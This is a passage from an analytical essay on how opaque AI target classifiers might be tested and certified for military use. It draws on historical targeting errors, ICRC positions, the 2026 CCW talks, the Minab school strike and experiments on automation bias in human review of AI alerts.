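Cummings uses two historical mistakes to show how the layers differ. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the people who reviewed the target missed the error.

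The satellite-guided bomb worked as its makers had promised. As with the out-of-date maps of Minab, a classifier probably wouldn't have helped, because planners would have given it a picture of whatever stood at the coordinates.

The other mistake happened on 14 April 1994 in northern Iraq, where American F-15s were enforcing a no-fly zone. Two F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet design, and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighters didn't know. One investigation found 130 human errors contributing to the shootdown.

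The 1994 shootdown of two US Black Hawks over northern Iraq, by American pilots who mistook them for Hinds, is about the best case for a classifier. Iraq flew Hinds and the US Army flew Black Hawks, so if a classifier had correctly identified the type, the pilots would also have known whose helicopters they were. But the Black Hawks were carrying external fuel tanks, which made them look more like Hinds, and a network trained only on pictures of Black Hawks without tanks might have made the same mistake.

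So the first premise is true, but a classifier can only deliver the part of it that belongs to the second layer.

The premise also implies that all mistakes are equal. Suppose 10,000 civilian vehicles use a road. Human crews would wrongly flag 200 of them, spread across every type. The classifier would wrongly flag only 100, but these would be all the water tankers on the road. Fewer people would be in danger overall, but anyone driving a water tanker would be certain to be flagged. If testers have found this pattern, it is easier to handle than scattered mistakes, because commanders can keep the system away from roads that water tankers use. If they haven't, the authority has certified the system for making fewer mistakes than people on average, without knowing that it flags every water tanker it sees.

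### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), a list of ten questions about military AI, raises a doubt about the second premise. In it, William Boothby, a retired air commodore and former deputy head of the Royal Air Force's legal services, asks whether acceptable test results are enough when a system may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons, since the same reasoning could later produce a disastrously wrong answer. Boothby leaves the question open.

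Classifiers can rely on the wrong features, as the radar networks that used background clutter did. But this causes mistakes only where those features stop occurring together with the right ones. Suppose a classifier recognises tanks partly by the marks their tracks leave in mud. On soft ground it may do as well as a classifier that looks at turrets and guns, but on a paved road it may fail. Tests on paved roads would reveal this even if nobody discovered that the classifier relied on the marks.

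Test results would therefore be enough if a force could guarantee that every use would resemble the tests. No force can guarantee this, and knowing why a classifier works helps to predict what it will do in conditions that the testers left out. This problem is smaller for aspirin, because human bodies don't change much from year to year and don't try to defeat the drug. Antibiotics are a closer comparison to weapons, because some pass their trials and later stop working as bacteria evolve resistance.

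This weakens the second premise without refuting it. Good test performance supports certifying a classifier for the tested conditions, and for other conditions when there are reasons to think the differences are harmless. Examining the classifier for false cues can provide some of those reasons. Even someone who cares only about performance should want this examination, because it provides evidence about future performance.

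Boothby also wants testers to list every factor that could make a system go wrong, such as bias, hacking or corrupted software, and to test for all of them. Nobody can list every false cue a learned classifier might rely on. An authority could more realistically require an independent team to spend a set amount of time and money looking for failures, and then publish the findings to the classifier's users.

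### Better than which people?

The third premise is an empirical claim, and the old public figures for Maven are evidence against it, because human analysts did better than the classifier. The result could well be different today, at least in good weather. Testers should check this by showing the classifier and human analysts the same vehicles.

Suppose the classifier and a crew identify the same 1,000 vehicles, each from a separate flight. On most vehicles, both are right or both are wrong, so those results don't show which is better. They differ on 45 vehicles. The classifier alone is right on 30 of these, and the crew alone is right on 15. If they were equally good, each of the 45 would be like a coin toss, and the classifier would be right on 30 or more about 2% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the classifier makes fewer mistakes on vehicles like these. But it took 1,000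 vehicles to get 45 informative results, and a test split by weather and vehicle type would need many more.

Whether a classifier outperforms people also depends on which people it is compared with. An F-15 pilot closing on a helicopter has seconds to decide, while a targeting team may have days and several sources of intelligence. A classifier that beats the pilot may do much worse than the team. If the force has time to use the team, the team is the right comparison, and certifying a classifier because it beats a rushed pilot would encourage commanders to rush.

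People probably perform better in exercises than in combat, because they know that nobody is shooting at them. Cummings points to research showing that time pressure leads people in combat to overlook relevant information. The classifier can also perform better in exercises, if the team playing the enemy is less inventive than a real enemy would be. Nobody knows which effect is bigger, so a small win in an exercise is weak evidence of which would do better in combat.

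### Soldiers, dogs and identical copies

Defenders of opaque classifiers often point out that soldiers are opaque too. Nobody can trace how a sentry's brain identifies a shape in the dark as an enemy, and people sincerely give wrong accounts of why they acted. Armed forces also rely on dogs to detect explosives, although handlers don't know how the dogs recognise them. If opacity ruled out certifying a classifier, it would seem to rule out using sentries and dogs as well.

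This shows that opacity can't be the whole objection, but not that a classifier deserves the same trust. People have a lifetime of experience with other people's mistakes, and can take for granted that a soldier who recognises a bus will still recognise it on its side. Cummings's example shows that they can't assume this about a network. The dog is a precedent for a more limited role, because when it signals that it smells explosives, somebody checks.

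A more serious reply is that soldiers differ from each other, whereas every copy of a classifier is the same. Suppose an unfamiliar tractor appears all over a war zone, and that each of 200 human crews has an independent 1% chance of mistaking it for a rocket launcher. On average two crews will make the mistake, and the chance that more than ten do is below one in 100,000. Now suppose that 200 drones carry the same classifier, and that there is a 1% chance that it mislabels this tractor. The average is still two. But 99 times out of 100 no drone makes the mistake, and the other time all 200 do. (Real drones would see the tractor from different angles, so the results would be a bit less uniform.)

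An enemy who finds a weakness in one copy of a classifier can use it against all the others. With human crews, somebody usually identifies a tractor correctly and can warn the rest.

The defenders reasonably answer that a force can log the classifier's inputs, replay them, retrain the network and send the correction to every copy, whereas each soldier has to learn from a mistake separately and can forget the lesson.

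Boothby, by contrast, argues that people's mistakes are easier to investigate than an AI system's. Investigators can identify and understand a human mistake, and others can learn from it, but it may be impossible to find out what went wrong in an AI system soon enough, or at all. The 130 errors that investigators found after the Black Hawk shootdown support the claim about people, but the claim about AI is too pessimistic for a classifier whose inputs survive. Engineers can run the same picture again with the fuel tanks removed and see whether the label changes, which nobody could do with the F-15 pilots. Boothby is right that this may not produce a general lesson, because the test could establish that the tanks caused this mistake without revealing which other helicopters the network would get wrong.

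Logging also works only if the log survives. A drone that destroys itself in the attack has to transmit its pictures first, which jamming may prevent. By the time somebody discovers that the target was a tractor, the other 199 drones may have attacked tractors as well. A certificate could limit this damage by requiring a force to give each new version to a few units first. If the first group has ten drones and each can attack only once, there can be at most ten wrong attacks before anyone investigates.

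### The ICRC's case for prohibition

The ICRC reaches a much stricter conclusion in the current version of its position paper on autonomous weapons, posted in March 2026. Customary law already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't pick the individual target, so directing the weapon means anticipating what will trigger it. According to the ICRC, a user who cannot understand, predict or explain the weapon's output can't anticipate this, and using the weapon is "tantamount to blind firing". The weapon would then be indiscriminate by nature, and no state could use it lawfully.

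The ICRC adds a second prohibition for weapons that are lawful in some places. For example, a weapon that attacks a certain type of troop carrier may be predictable in an empty desert, but the attack is indiscriminate if its user turns it on where civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it. The ICRC wants a treaty to state both prohibitions because states disagree about how much follows from existing law.

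None of this applies directly to a classifier that only draws boxes on an analyst's screen, because the ICRC leaves decision aids out of the paper.

Whether the ICRC's proposed ban would cover an opaque but well-tested classifier depends partly on whether its wording uses "or" or "and". In some places the ICRC describes the forbidden weapon as one whose user is unable to "understand, predict or explain" its output. This most naturally means that the user can do none of the three, so the ban would not cover a classifier with predictable results. In its recommendations, however, the ICRC would ban weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Under this wording, a weapon seems to need all three to be permitted, so predictability alone would not be enough.

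The ICRC's reasoning fits the first wording better. A commander limits a weapon's effects by predicting them, and an explanation helps with this only as far as it improves the prediction. Explanations also help people investigate possible violations after an attack, and the ICRC says that legal reviewers must consider requirements of this kind too. That is a reason to demand logs and replays, but not to call a predictable weapon indiscriminate.

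The understanding that the ICRC asks for is also fairly modest. Users should understand the weapon's sensors, its target profile and its likely effects, including the risk of error. The ICRC compares this with knowing whether a precision bomb uses GPS or a laser, because an enemy can fake GPS signals or block a laser with smoke. A user doesn't need to know how the laser works. Testers can similarly tell users how darkness, fog and known decoys affect a classifier.

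The target profile is harder to determine, because nobody can read it from a classifier's weights as they can from a mine's specification. A strict reader of the ICRC's paper could reject any large network for this reason.

A certified error rate might count as a prediction. The ICRC is doubtful about drone swarms whose behaviour people can describe only with probabilities, but elsewhere it asks only for a "reasonable degree of certainty", so it can't mean to rule out probabilities altogether. Artillery is also probabilistic, since gunners know how widely their shells scatter but not where the next one will land. However, a commander knows which civilians are at risk from a stray shell, because it usually lands near the point the gunner chose, while a classifier's mistake can send a weapon to a bus anywhere in the search area.

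The ICRC's main example of a dangerously opaque weapon is one that goes on learning after its user has activated it. Most target classifiers don't do this, because their weights are frozen. Miller (2025), a philosopher, thinks that unpredictability may be low if a weapon can't learn during a mission. Freezing the weights helps because the same picture then gets the same label in the test and in the attack, provided the hardware does the arithmetic in the same way. It also makes it possible to certify a particular version.

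But the images in an attack are new, and a frozen network can fail on them just as badly. The ICRC seems to recognize this. At the end of its paper, it lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely to be unpredictable, without limiting this to weapons that learn during the attack. The ICRC's general concern therefore still applies to a frozen classifier, even though its clearest example does not, and the developers would still have to show that the classifier's effects are predictable where the force wants to use it.

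### Who answers for a mistake

A separate objection concerns responsibility, which the ICRC's paper deliberately leaves aside. This objection would apply even to a classifier with an excellent record. When a weapon that uses the classifier eventually destroys a bus by mistake, the commander can say that the system was certified, the certifier can say that it passed the tests, and the developer can say that nobody can know why a network makes a particular mistake.

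Miller denies that this leaves a gap in moral responsibility. Officials and commanders are responsible for the harm if they deploy a weapon when they know, or should know, that its results are unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who knew this share that responsibility. Miller calls this collective responsibility, meaning that the people involved are jointly responsible, not that the blame belongs to an institution and to no one in it. Miller treats whether the law has a gap as a separate question.

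Certification makes it easier to assign responsibility for some mistakes than for others. If the commander used the weapon at dusk and the certificate covered only daylight, the commander is responsible. If the testers never included buses, they and whoever approved the test plan are responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign when a mistake occurs within the certified conditions and at the rate the certificate predicted, because nobody has been careless. The people who accepted that rate are responsible for accepting it, as officials are when they approve a vaccine with rare side effects, but it would be odd to punish them for a single misidentified bus.

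That may be the right result morally, but it probably won't satisfy the families of the passengers. But it isn't unique to opaque weapons. Cummings thinks the line of accountability for the embassy bombing was quite clear, yet mapmakers, intelligence officers and reviewers all contributed to the bombing, and the bomb's guidance was well understood.

Opacity makes it easier for each person to blame another, because investigators may be unable to tell a training fault from a testing fault. The best remedy is to assign responsibility before anyone uses the weapon. Boothby observes that commanders are entitled to assume the state has issued them lawful systems, as long as they keep to the stated limits. The state and its reviewers must therefore answer for what happens within those limits. Cummings would also end the US practice of indemnifying weapons manufacturers against battlefield accidents.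 This would give companies a strong reason to look for false cues themselves, though it might also lead some to hide what they found.

### Thresholds set by consequence

A middle position between a ban and a general licence combines two ideas. Boothby suggests states could treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and set different thresholds according to what a system does and how bad its mistakes would be. The ICRC would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the others to attacking objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, with limits on time, area and the number of attacks.

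Boothby imagines a scale from zero to ten, with ten for a decision to use nuclear weapons. No test can show absolute confidence, so a requirement of ten amounts to a ban. For other uses, a threshold needs a unit. One possibility is the number of wrongful attacks that a government will tolerate per mission:

highest acceptable false alarm rate = tolerated wrongful attacks per mission / non-targets met per mission

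Suppose a government tolerates one wrongful attack in 1,000 missions, and the weapon attacks everything it labels as a target. The last column below applies the 3/n rule to a test with no false alarms.

| Non-targets met per mission | Highest acceptable false alarm rate | Independent trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (one in every ten missions) | 1% | 300 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.001% | 300,000 |

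Keeping civilians out of the area therefore helps the certifier more than any likely improvement in the network, because it reduces the harm and makes the required evidence feasible to collect. This is the main reason to take the middle position seriously, and it holds for opaque and transparent classifiers alike.

Armed forces already limit their use of autonomous weapons in similar ways. According to the ICRC, they typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always under a human supervisor who can intervene. Miller reaches similar conditions from moral philosophy, arguing that a small warhead, a short range and a trench line that civilians left long ago each make some loss of control easier to accept. Miller would still prohibit weapons that no human can override.

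This position has weaknesses. An area without civilians may still contain friendly forces, such as the Black Hawks. These have to count as non-targets, and a weapon that attacks "helicopters" because all helicopters are military by nature would have killed the same 26 people. Somebody also has to know that the area is empty and will still be empty when the weapon strikes, because the classifier can't determine this.

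An authority can most easily certify the weapon where its classifier is least useful. If everything in an area is enemy armour, a crude sensor may do. The classifier is most valuable in mixed traffic, where, according to the table, certification would require hundreds of thousands of trials. Even in an empty desert, it would help the weapon ignore rocks, burnt-out wrecks and decoys. It may help considerably at sea, where navies already use such weapons. But commanders who have a certified weapon for the desert will be tempted to take it into town, particularly if they are losing. Boothby expects states fighting for survival to pursue any technology that gives them a significant advantage.

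### The 2026 talks in Geneva

Governments have argued about much the same questions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts worked on elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The group revised its draft several times. The version of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025), would have prohibited using such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. This condition depends on predicting the weapon's effects, and the draft did not require anyone to explain how a weapon picks its targets. It asked states to use testing and training to make sure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limits. It also said that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human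 intervention, including through "real-time machine learning". A classifier with frozen weights would have met this condition.

By July 2026 the draft had become stricter about opacity but looser about targets. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed a new requirement that the weapons' functioning be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It also objected that the draft no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature, and asked for that restriction to be restored. For certifiers this was a poor exchange. "Explainable" could mean almost anything, while the target restriction is something people can check. The restriction also rules out many of the cases in which the classifier's label is weak evidence of legal status.

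Delegates spent part of the final session, from 31 August to 4 September, discussing requirements that systems be predictable and explainable. The session's automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records that Mexico and Peru supported explainability and traceability. Ukraine, which uses many drones, called predictability and reliability common sense. Australia and Singapore wanted to qualify the requirements with "adequately" or "sufficiently". Australia argued that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement.

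Britain also wanted to add "sufficiently" before "predictable", and asked that a system's behaviour be explainable to the people who decide about its development and use. It wanted to drop "traceable", arguing that engineers use the word to mean reconstructing the data and decision logic behind an output, which is close to explainability.

A large network could meet a modest reading of "explainable" but not a strict one, as with the similar demand in Directive 3000.09. The adverb in Australia's version would let a state certify an opaque classifier for some uses, which a strict version without it might not allow.

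The group adopted a report at the end of the session. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a text defining the weapons, agreed by nearly 130 countries. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticised the report for not reflecting all the progress states had made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The number of states that accepted the group's draft as a basis for negotiations rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

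The decision fell to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count halfway through the conference. That count includes states that were only open to a binding agreement. Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons.

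*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) recounts how the majority gave way step by step on the last night. At about two in the morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

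The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and only then will states decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty. In the meantime, each state's legal reviewers have to decide for themselves how much explanation to demand.

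## Human judgement when the classifier only advises

A government that can't decide how much explanation to demand has the easier option of keeping the classifier advisory, so that the software marks a vehicle and a person decides what to do about it. Under American rules, this can exempt the classifier from senior review and perhaps from legal review. The usual justification for holding an opaque advisory classifier to a lower standard is that the person will catch its mistakes before anyone acts on them.

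The idea is sound for some machines. A kitchen smoke alarm can go off every time someone burns toast, because looking takes a few seconds and nearly always settles the matter. For a target classifier, the argument works only if four things are true of the people who review its alerts:

1. They have evidence that comes neither from the classifier nor from the records behind its recommendation.
2. They have time to use that evidence.
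3. They know the classifier's weaknesses, such as which civilian vehicles it tends to mistake for targets.
4. They have real authority to refuse an alert, without having to prove the machine wrong or risk their careers.

An analyst who sees only the frame the software has marked has very little independent evidence. A second look may still help, since a person might notice a child or a trailer full of hay, but it can't reveal what is under a tarpaulin. Analysts can also lose their authority through procedure, because if an attack goes ahead unless somebody objects within 30 seconds, a busy analyst approves it by doing nothing.

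### How many wrong alerts a reviewer removes

In the earlier example, a drone watches 1,000 vehicles, 10 of them targets, and its classifier raises on average 9.5 true alerts and 9.9 false ones. Suppose a careful reviewer with independent evidence rejects 80% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the true ones. That leaves about 9.0 true alerts (0.95 × 9.5) and 2.0 false ones (0.20 × 9.9), so about 82% of the approved alerts are correct. A deferential reviewer might keep every true alert but reject only 30% of the false ones, leaving 9.5 true alerts and 6.9 false ones, so about 58% of the approved alerts would be correct.

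| | No review | Deferential reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts approved | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| False alerts approved | 9.9 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| Share correct, 1,000 vehicles | 49% | 58% | 82% |
| Share correct, 10,000 vehicles | 9% | 12% | 31% |

The last row is for the same 10 targets in heavier traffic. Even the careful reviewer would then approve more than two false alerts for every true one.

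To reach 82% without any review, the classifier would need a false alarm rate of about 0.2% instead of 1%, so a careful reviewer makes up for a classifier that is nearly five times worse. The deferential reviewer makes up only for the difference between 0.7% and 1%. If an authority relaxes the false alarm standard fivefold because it expects careful review, but the reviewers are deferential, the system it approves will pass 6.9 wrong alerts per 1,000 vehicles instead of 2.

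The 80% rejection rate has to be measured on the classifier's own false alerts, not taken from a general test of how well analysts recognise vehicles. Many of the vehicles that fool the classifier will also be hard for people to recognise. Suppose an analyst correctly recognises 95% of ordinary civilian vehicles but only half of the tractors that face the camera at dusk. If those tractors cause three-quarters of the false alerts and ordinary vehicles cause the rest, the analyst will reject about 61% of the false alerts (0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.95).

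A reviewer also gets no alert for anything the classifier misses. In the example, the classifier misses half a target per 1,000 vehicles on average, and the careful reviewer wrongly rejects about as many again, so the force misses roughly one target in ten. Overlooking civilians is more dangerous. Suppose the software should also mark buses so that crews hold their fire, but it misses one parked beside a tank. The alert for the tank is correct, so a reviewer who checks only whether it is a tank will approve it.

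People tend to stop looking for problems that an automated aid doesn't flag. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with an aid that prompted them when something needed attention. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, while students without it responded to the same events 97% of the time.

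### Experiments with unreliable advice

Automation bias can turn the careful reviewer into the deferential one without any change in the software or the orders.

Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands published an experiment in 2009 that comes close to the military problem. They tested a combat identification aid, which sends a signal to a possible target and waits for a friendly transponder to reply. If one replies, the target is a friend. If none does, the aid shows "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has broken. Soldiers have to decide how much weight to give an "unknown" result. They have more reason to shoot if 80% of unknowns are enemies than if 67% are.

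The 24 participants identified targets in a simulation, both with and without the aid. Wang and colleagues varied the aid's reliability and told half the participants how reliable it was. They measured reliance by how much the aid's answer shifted a participant's general readiness to shoot. Participants who were told the reliability adjusted their reliance more appropriately than those who had to work it out. In a 2011 follow-up, Heather Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson compared ways of displaying reliability on the screen. People relied on the aid more appropriately when a single symbol showed both the target's identity and the aid's reliability.

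So stating reliability helped, at least in small simulations where the researchers controlled the true figure. In a war, the figure an analyst needs changes with the share of targets in the traffic. Calling the classifier in the running example "99% accurate" would be true but would badly mislead the person checking its alerts. "About half the alerts on this road are wrong" would be more useful, but someone would first have to estimate the share of targets on that road.

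Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants classified an aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short familiarisation course could therefore do harm if it leaves operators overconfident.

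Participants also responded differently when the researchers described the aid as highly competent. "Certified" is a description of this kind, so a certificate meant to limit how people use a classifier might make them check it less. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were members of the public answering a survey, and trained crews might behave differently. Testers could easily check this by telling half the crews in a trial that the classifier is certified and comparing the results.

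Colin Holbrook and colleagues (also 2024) studied decisions to kill. They first showed participants pictures of what a drone strike does to civilians, so that they would take the task seriously. They then flashed a series of other pictures on a screen, each for less than a second and with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One picture came back without its symbol, and participants said whether it showed an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants then decided whether to fire a missile.

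When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in 58% of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67% in the second (423 people). Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, but their final answers were little better than guesses. Making the robot look more human had a modest effect.

These reversals are less foolish than they sound. The participants had only a fading memory of a picture, and nobody had told them that the advice was random. Deferring to a second opinion is sensible if its source is at least as reliable as oneself, but Holbrook and colleagues gave participants no way to find out whether it was. Analysts who can replay the video or ask for another camera angle are in a better position, so the experiment is mainly a warning about those who can't.

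Expertise doesn't stop people from being misled by a machine's bad advice. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with training in AI, a set of written cases and advice from a language model. The group that received some advice with planted errors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the group whose advice had no errors. The doctors were free to ignore the advice and to consult other sources. Diagnosis differs from targeting in many ways, but an analyst who is tired and under fire is unlikely to do better than these doctors did.

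Explanations of AI advice have mostly been a disappointing remedy for misplaced trust. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive, with and without explanations. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Giuseppe Romeo and Daniela Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies of automation bias and concluded that explanations are often insufficient to improve accuracy, and that technical or misleading ones can strengthen misplaced trust. Romeo and Conti saw more promise in designs that make users verify the answer themselves.

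Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's help and found that explanations did reduce overreliance when they made the answer much easier to check. A line drawn through a maze is easy to check, but a bright patch over a turret is harder because the reviewer still has to work out what the patch means. An enlarged picture of the vehicle from a second camera, or the date on which someone last confirmed a building's use, would probably help a reviewer more than any explanation of the network's weights.

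Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and similar methods and found that they reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but that people liked them least. An armed force can order its analysts to use an unpopular interface, but it should expect them to look for ways around it.

### The strike on the school in Minab

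On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile hit a school in Minab that stood within the same walls as a Revolutionary Guard base. According to a reconstruction by the news agency AP (2026), it had been a separate, fenced-off school for over a decade. United Nations investigators concluded that the missile was aimed at the school building, as Gulf News reports in *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. On that account, the mistake happened before anyone fired, since neither a stray missile nor damage to the base next door explains the deaths. The US government rejects the investigators' findings.

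The UN investigators put the death toll at 157, including 123 children. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name and estimates the total at between 157 and 168. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and some accounts put the toll above 170. The local prosecutor's figure is 156, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026).

An American official told AP that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that this information didn't reach enough of the intelligence and military staffs. The people who developed the target didn't know it was a school. Wes Bryant, a former official of the Pentagon's civilian protection office, said colleagues knew the list of protected sites was out of date, and that staff cuts had stopped the office's work to update it.

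How far AI contributed to the Minab strike remains unsettled. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises the most detailed claims, which Bloomberg reported. Bloomberg's sources, people involved in the internal review, said that military records still labelled the site a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven Smart System recommended it as a target. They said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, trusted the recommendations too much. They also said that the software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site.

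Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg described Maven as informing people who decided, which is compatible with his view. In its reconstruction, AP blamed the records and the review process and didn't mention AI.

If Bloomberg's sources are right, people approved the target and verification failed. The case is weak evidence about opaque classifiers, because none of these accounts describes a network mislabelling a picture. A transparent program that read the same record would have recommended the same building. The case is more relevant to the need for independent evidence. A reviewer who checks a recommendation against the database it came from will find that the two agree, and adding reviewers who make the same check doesn't help. For errors of this kind, the careful reviewer's rejection rate is close to zero, not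 80%, unless somebody looks at recent imagery, where a fence and a schoolyard might have been visible, or asks the analyst who already knew.

The role of speed is harder to judge. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) notes that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and nobody could have examined that many afresh in a day. But armed forces usually prepare the targets for an opening attack beforehand, and the Minab record had been wrong for years. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors if it simply copied current tasks. That explanation fits what is public about Minab better than the idea that an operator was rushed.

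The official investigation should settle some of this, but the Pentagon hasn't released it. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported a plan to withhold them until after the midterm elections. They were still unpublished on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote. By contrast, when an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details within a month.

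### Practical judgement and seconds per target

Those who debated human approval in Washington that autumn had Minab in mind. On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutes. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports.

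One of the five, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, later told O'Connor that the time operators have to review the intelligence behind a target is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. Airwars goes further in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account of a fictional attack, and asserts that human oversight is steadily disappearing. These are informed opinions, but none comes with a measurement of how long reviewers spend on a target or how often they reject one.

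In a widely cited April 2024 report in +972 Magazine, the journalist Yuval Abraham quoted Israeli intelligence officers on their use of Lavender, a system that suggests people as targets. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the users knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military replied that its analysts must examine each target independently. If the officer's description is accurate, the reviewers were mainly checking for women marked by mistake and would have missed nearly all other errors.

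Wood and Rebera are more hopeful about people. They defend practical judgement, the trained ability to see what a particular situation calls for, as a way to use opaque systems responsibly. An experienced operator may sense that an alert is wrong before being able to say why, and Wood and Rebera think this intuition can be a legitimate part of using the system well. On this view, the classifier can stay opaque to its users as long as the force picks and trains the right ones, much as Wood's dog handlers learn to work with one dog.

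People in some jobs, such as fire commanders and chess players, make good decisions quickly without analysing them. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, tried in 2009 to settle when people should trust it. They agreed that the surroundings must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and that people must have had the chance to learn those cues through practice with good feedback.

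Targeting often fails the second condition. An analyst who wrongly approves a truck may never learn what was in it. After the 2019 strike near Barisha on a vehicle that Maven had flagged, the US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm. Shabibi reports that it later opened a second review and never released the results. Operators who learn only of their successes will become more confident without becoming more accurate. Lewis makes a similar point about institutions, telling O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards".

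Training can weaken human judgement if it teaches operators to defer to the system. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software, which followed programmed rules rather than learned ones, had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and the US Army had trained such crews to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought the software would probably have changed its classification if the crew had waited.

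The disagreement is partly about conditions that a force can control. Wood and Rebera's case is strong when an analyst has ten minutes, a second sensor and years of honest feedback. The critics are right about an analyst with 20 seconds and a queue, because even a virtuous analyst can't find out what is in a truck under those conditions.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, think that controlling each decision amounts to micromanagement as machines become more capable, and propose that people command them instead. Their model is mission command, in which a commander states the intent, the constraints and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. People would then make their judgements earlier, when they have more time. But in the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues use, trust depends on competence at the assigned task.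 A commander knows a lieutenant's competence from training and shared work, but can know a classifier's only from tests. If people judge only the mission and not each alert, the lower standard for a decision aid is no longer justified, and the classifier needs the same evidence as an autonomous weapon.

### Certifying the crew with the classifier

Because human review can help a lot or hardly at all, an authority that wants to count on it has to test and certify the person and the machine as one system, not just test each separately. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were greatest in tasks that required choosing between options. Pairs tended to do better when the people alone were better than the AI.

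A joint trial should therefore measure the crew alone, the classifier alone and the two together on comparable vehicles. It should use ordinary crews, working at the pace expected in war with the sensors and databases they would have then. Testers should plant false alerts like those the classifier is known to produce, and leave some targets and some buses unmarked. After Minab, they should also plant stale records, such as a file that calls a building a barracks when recent imagery shows a playground, and count how many crews notice.

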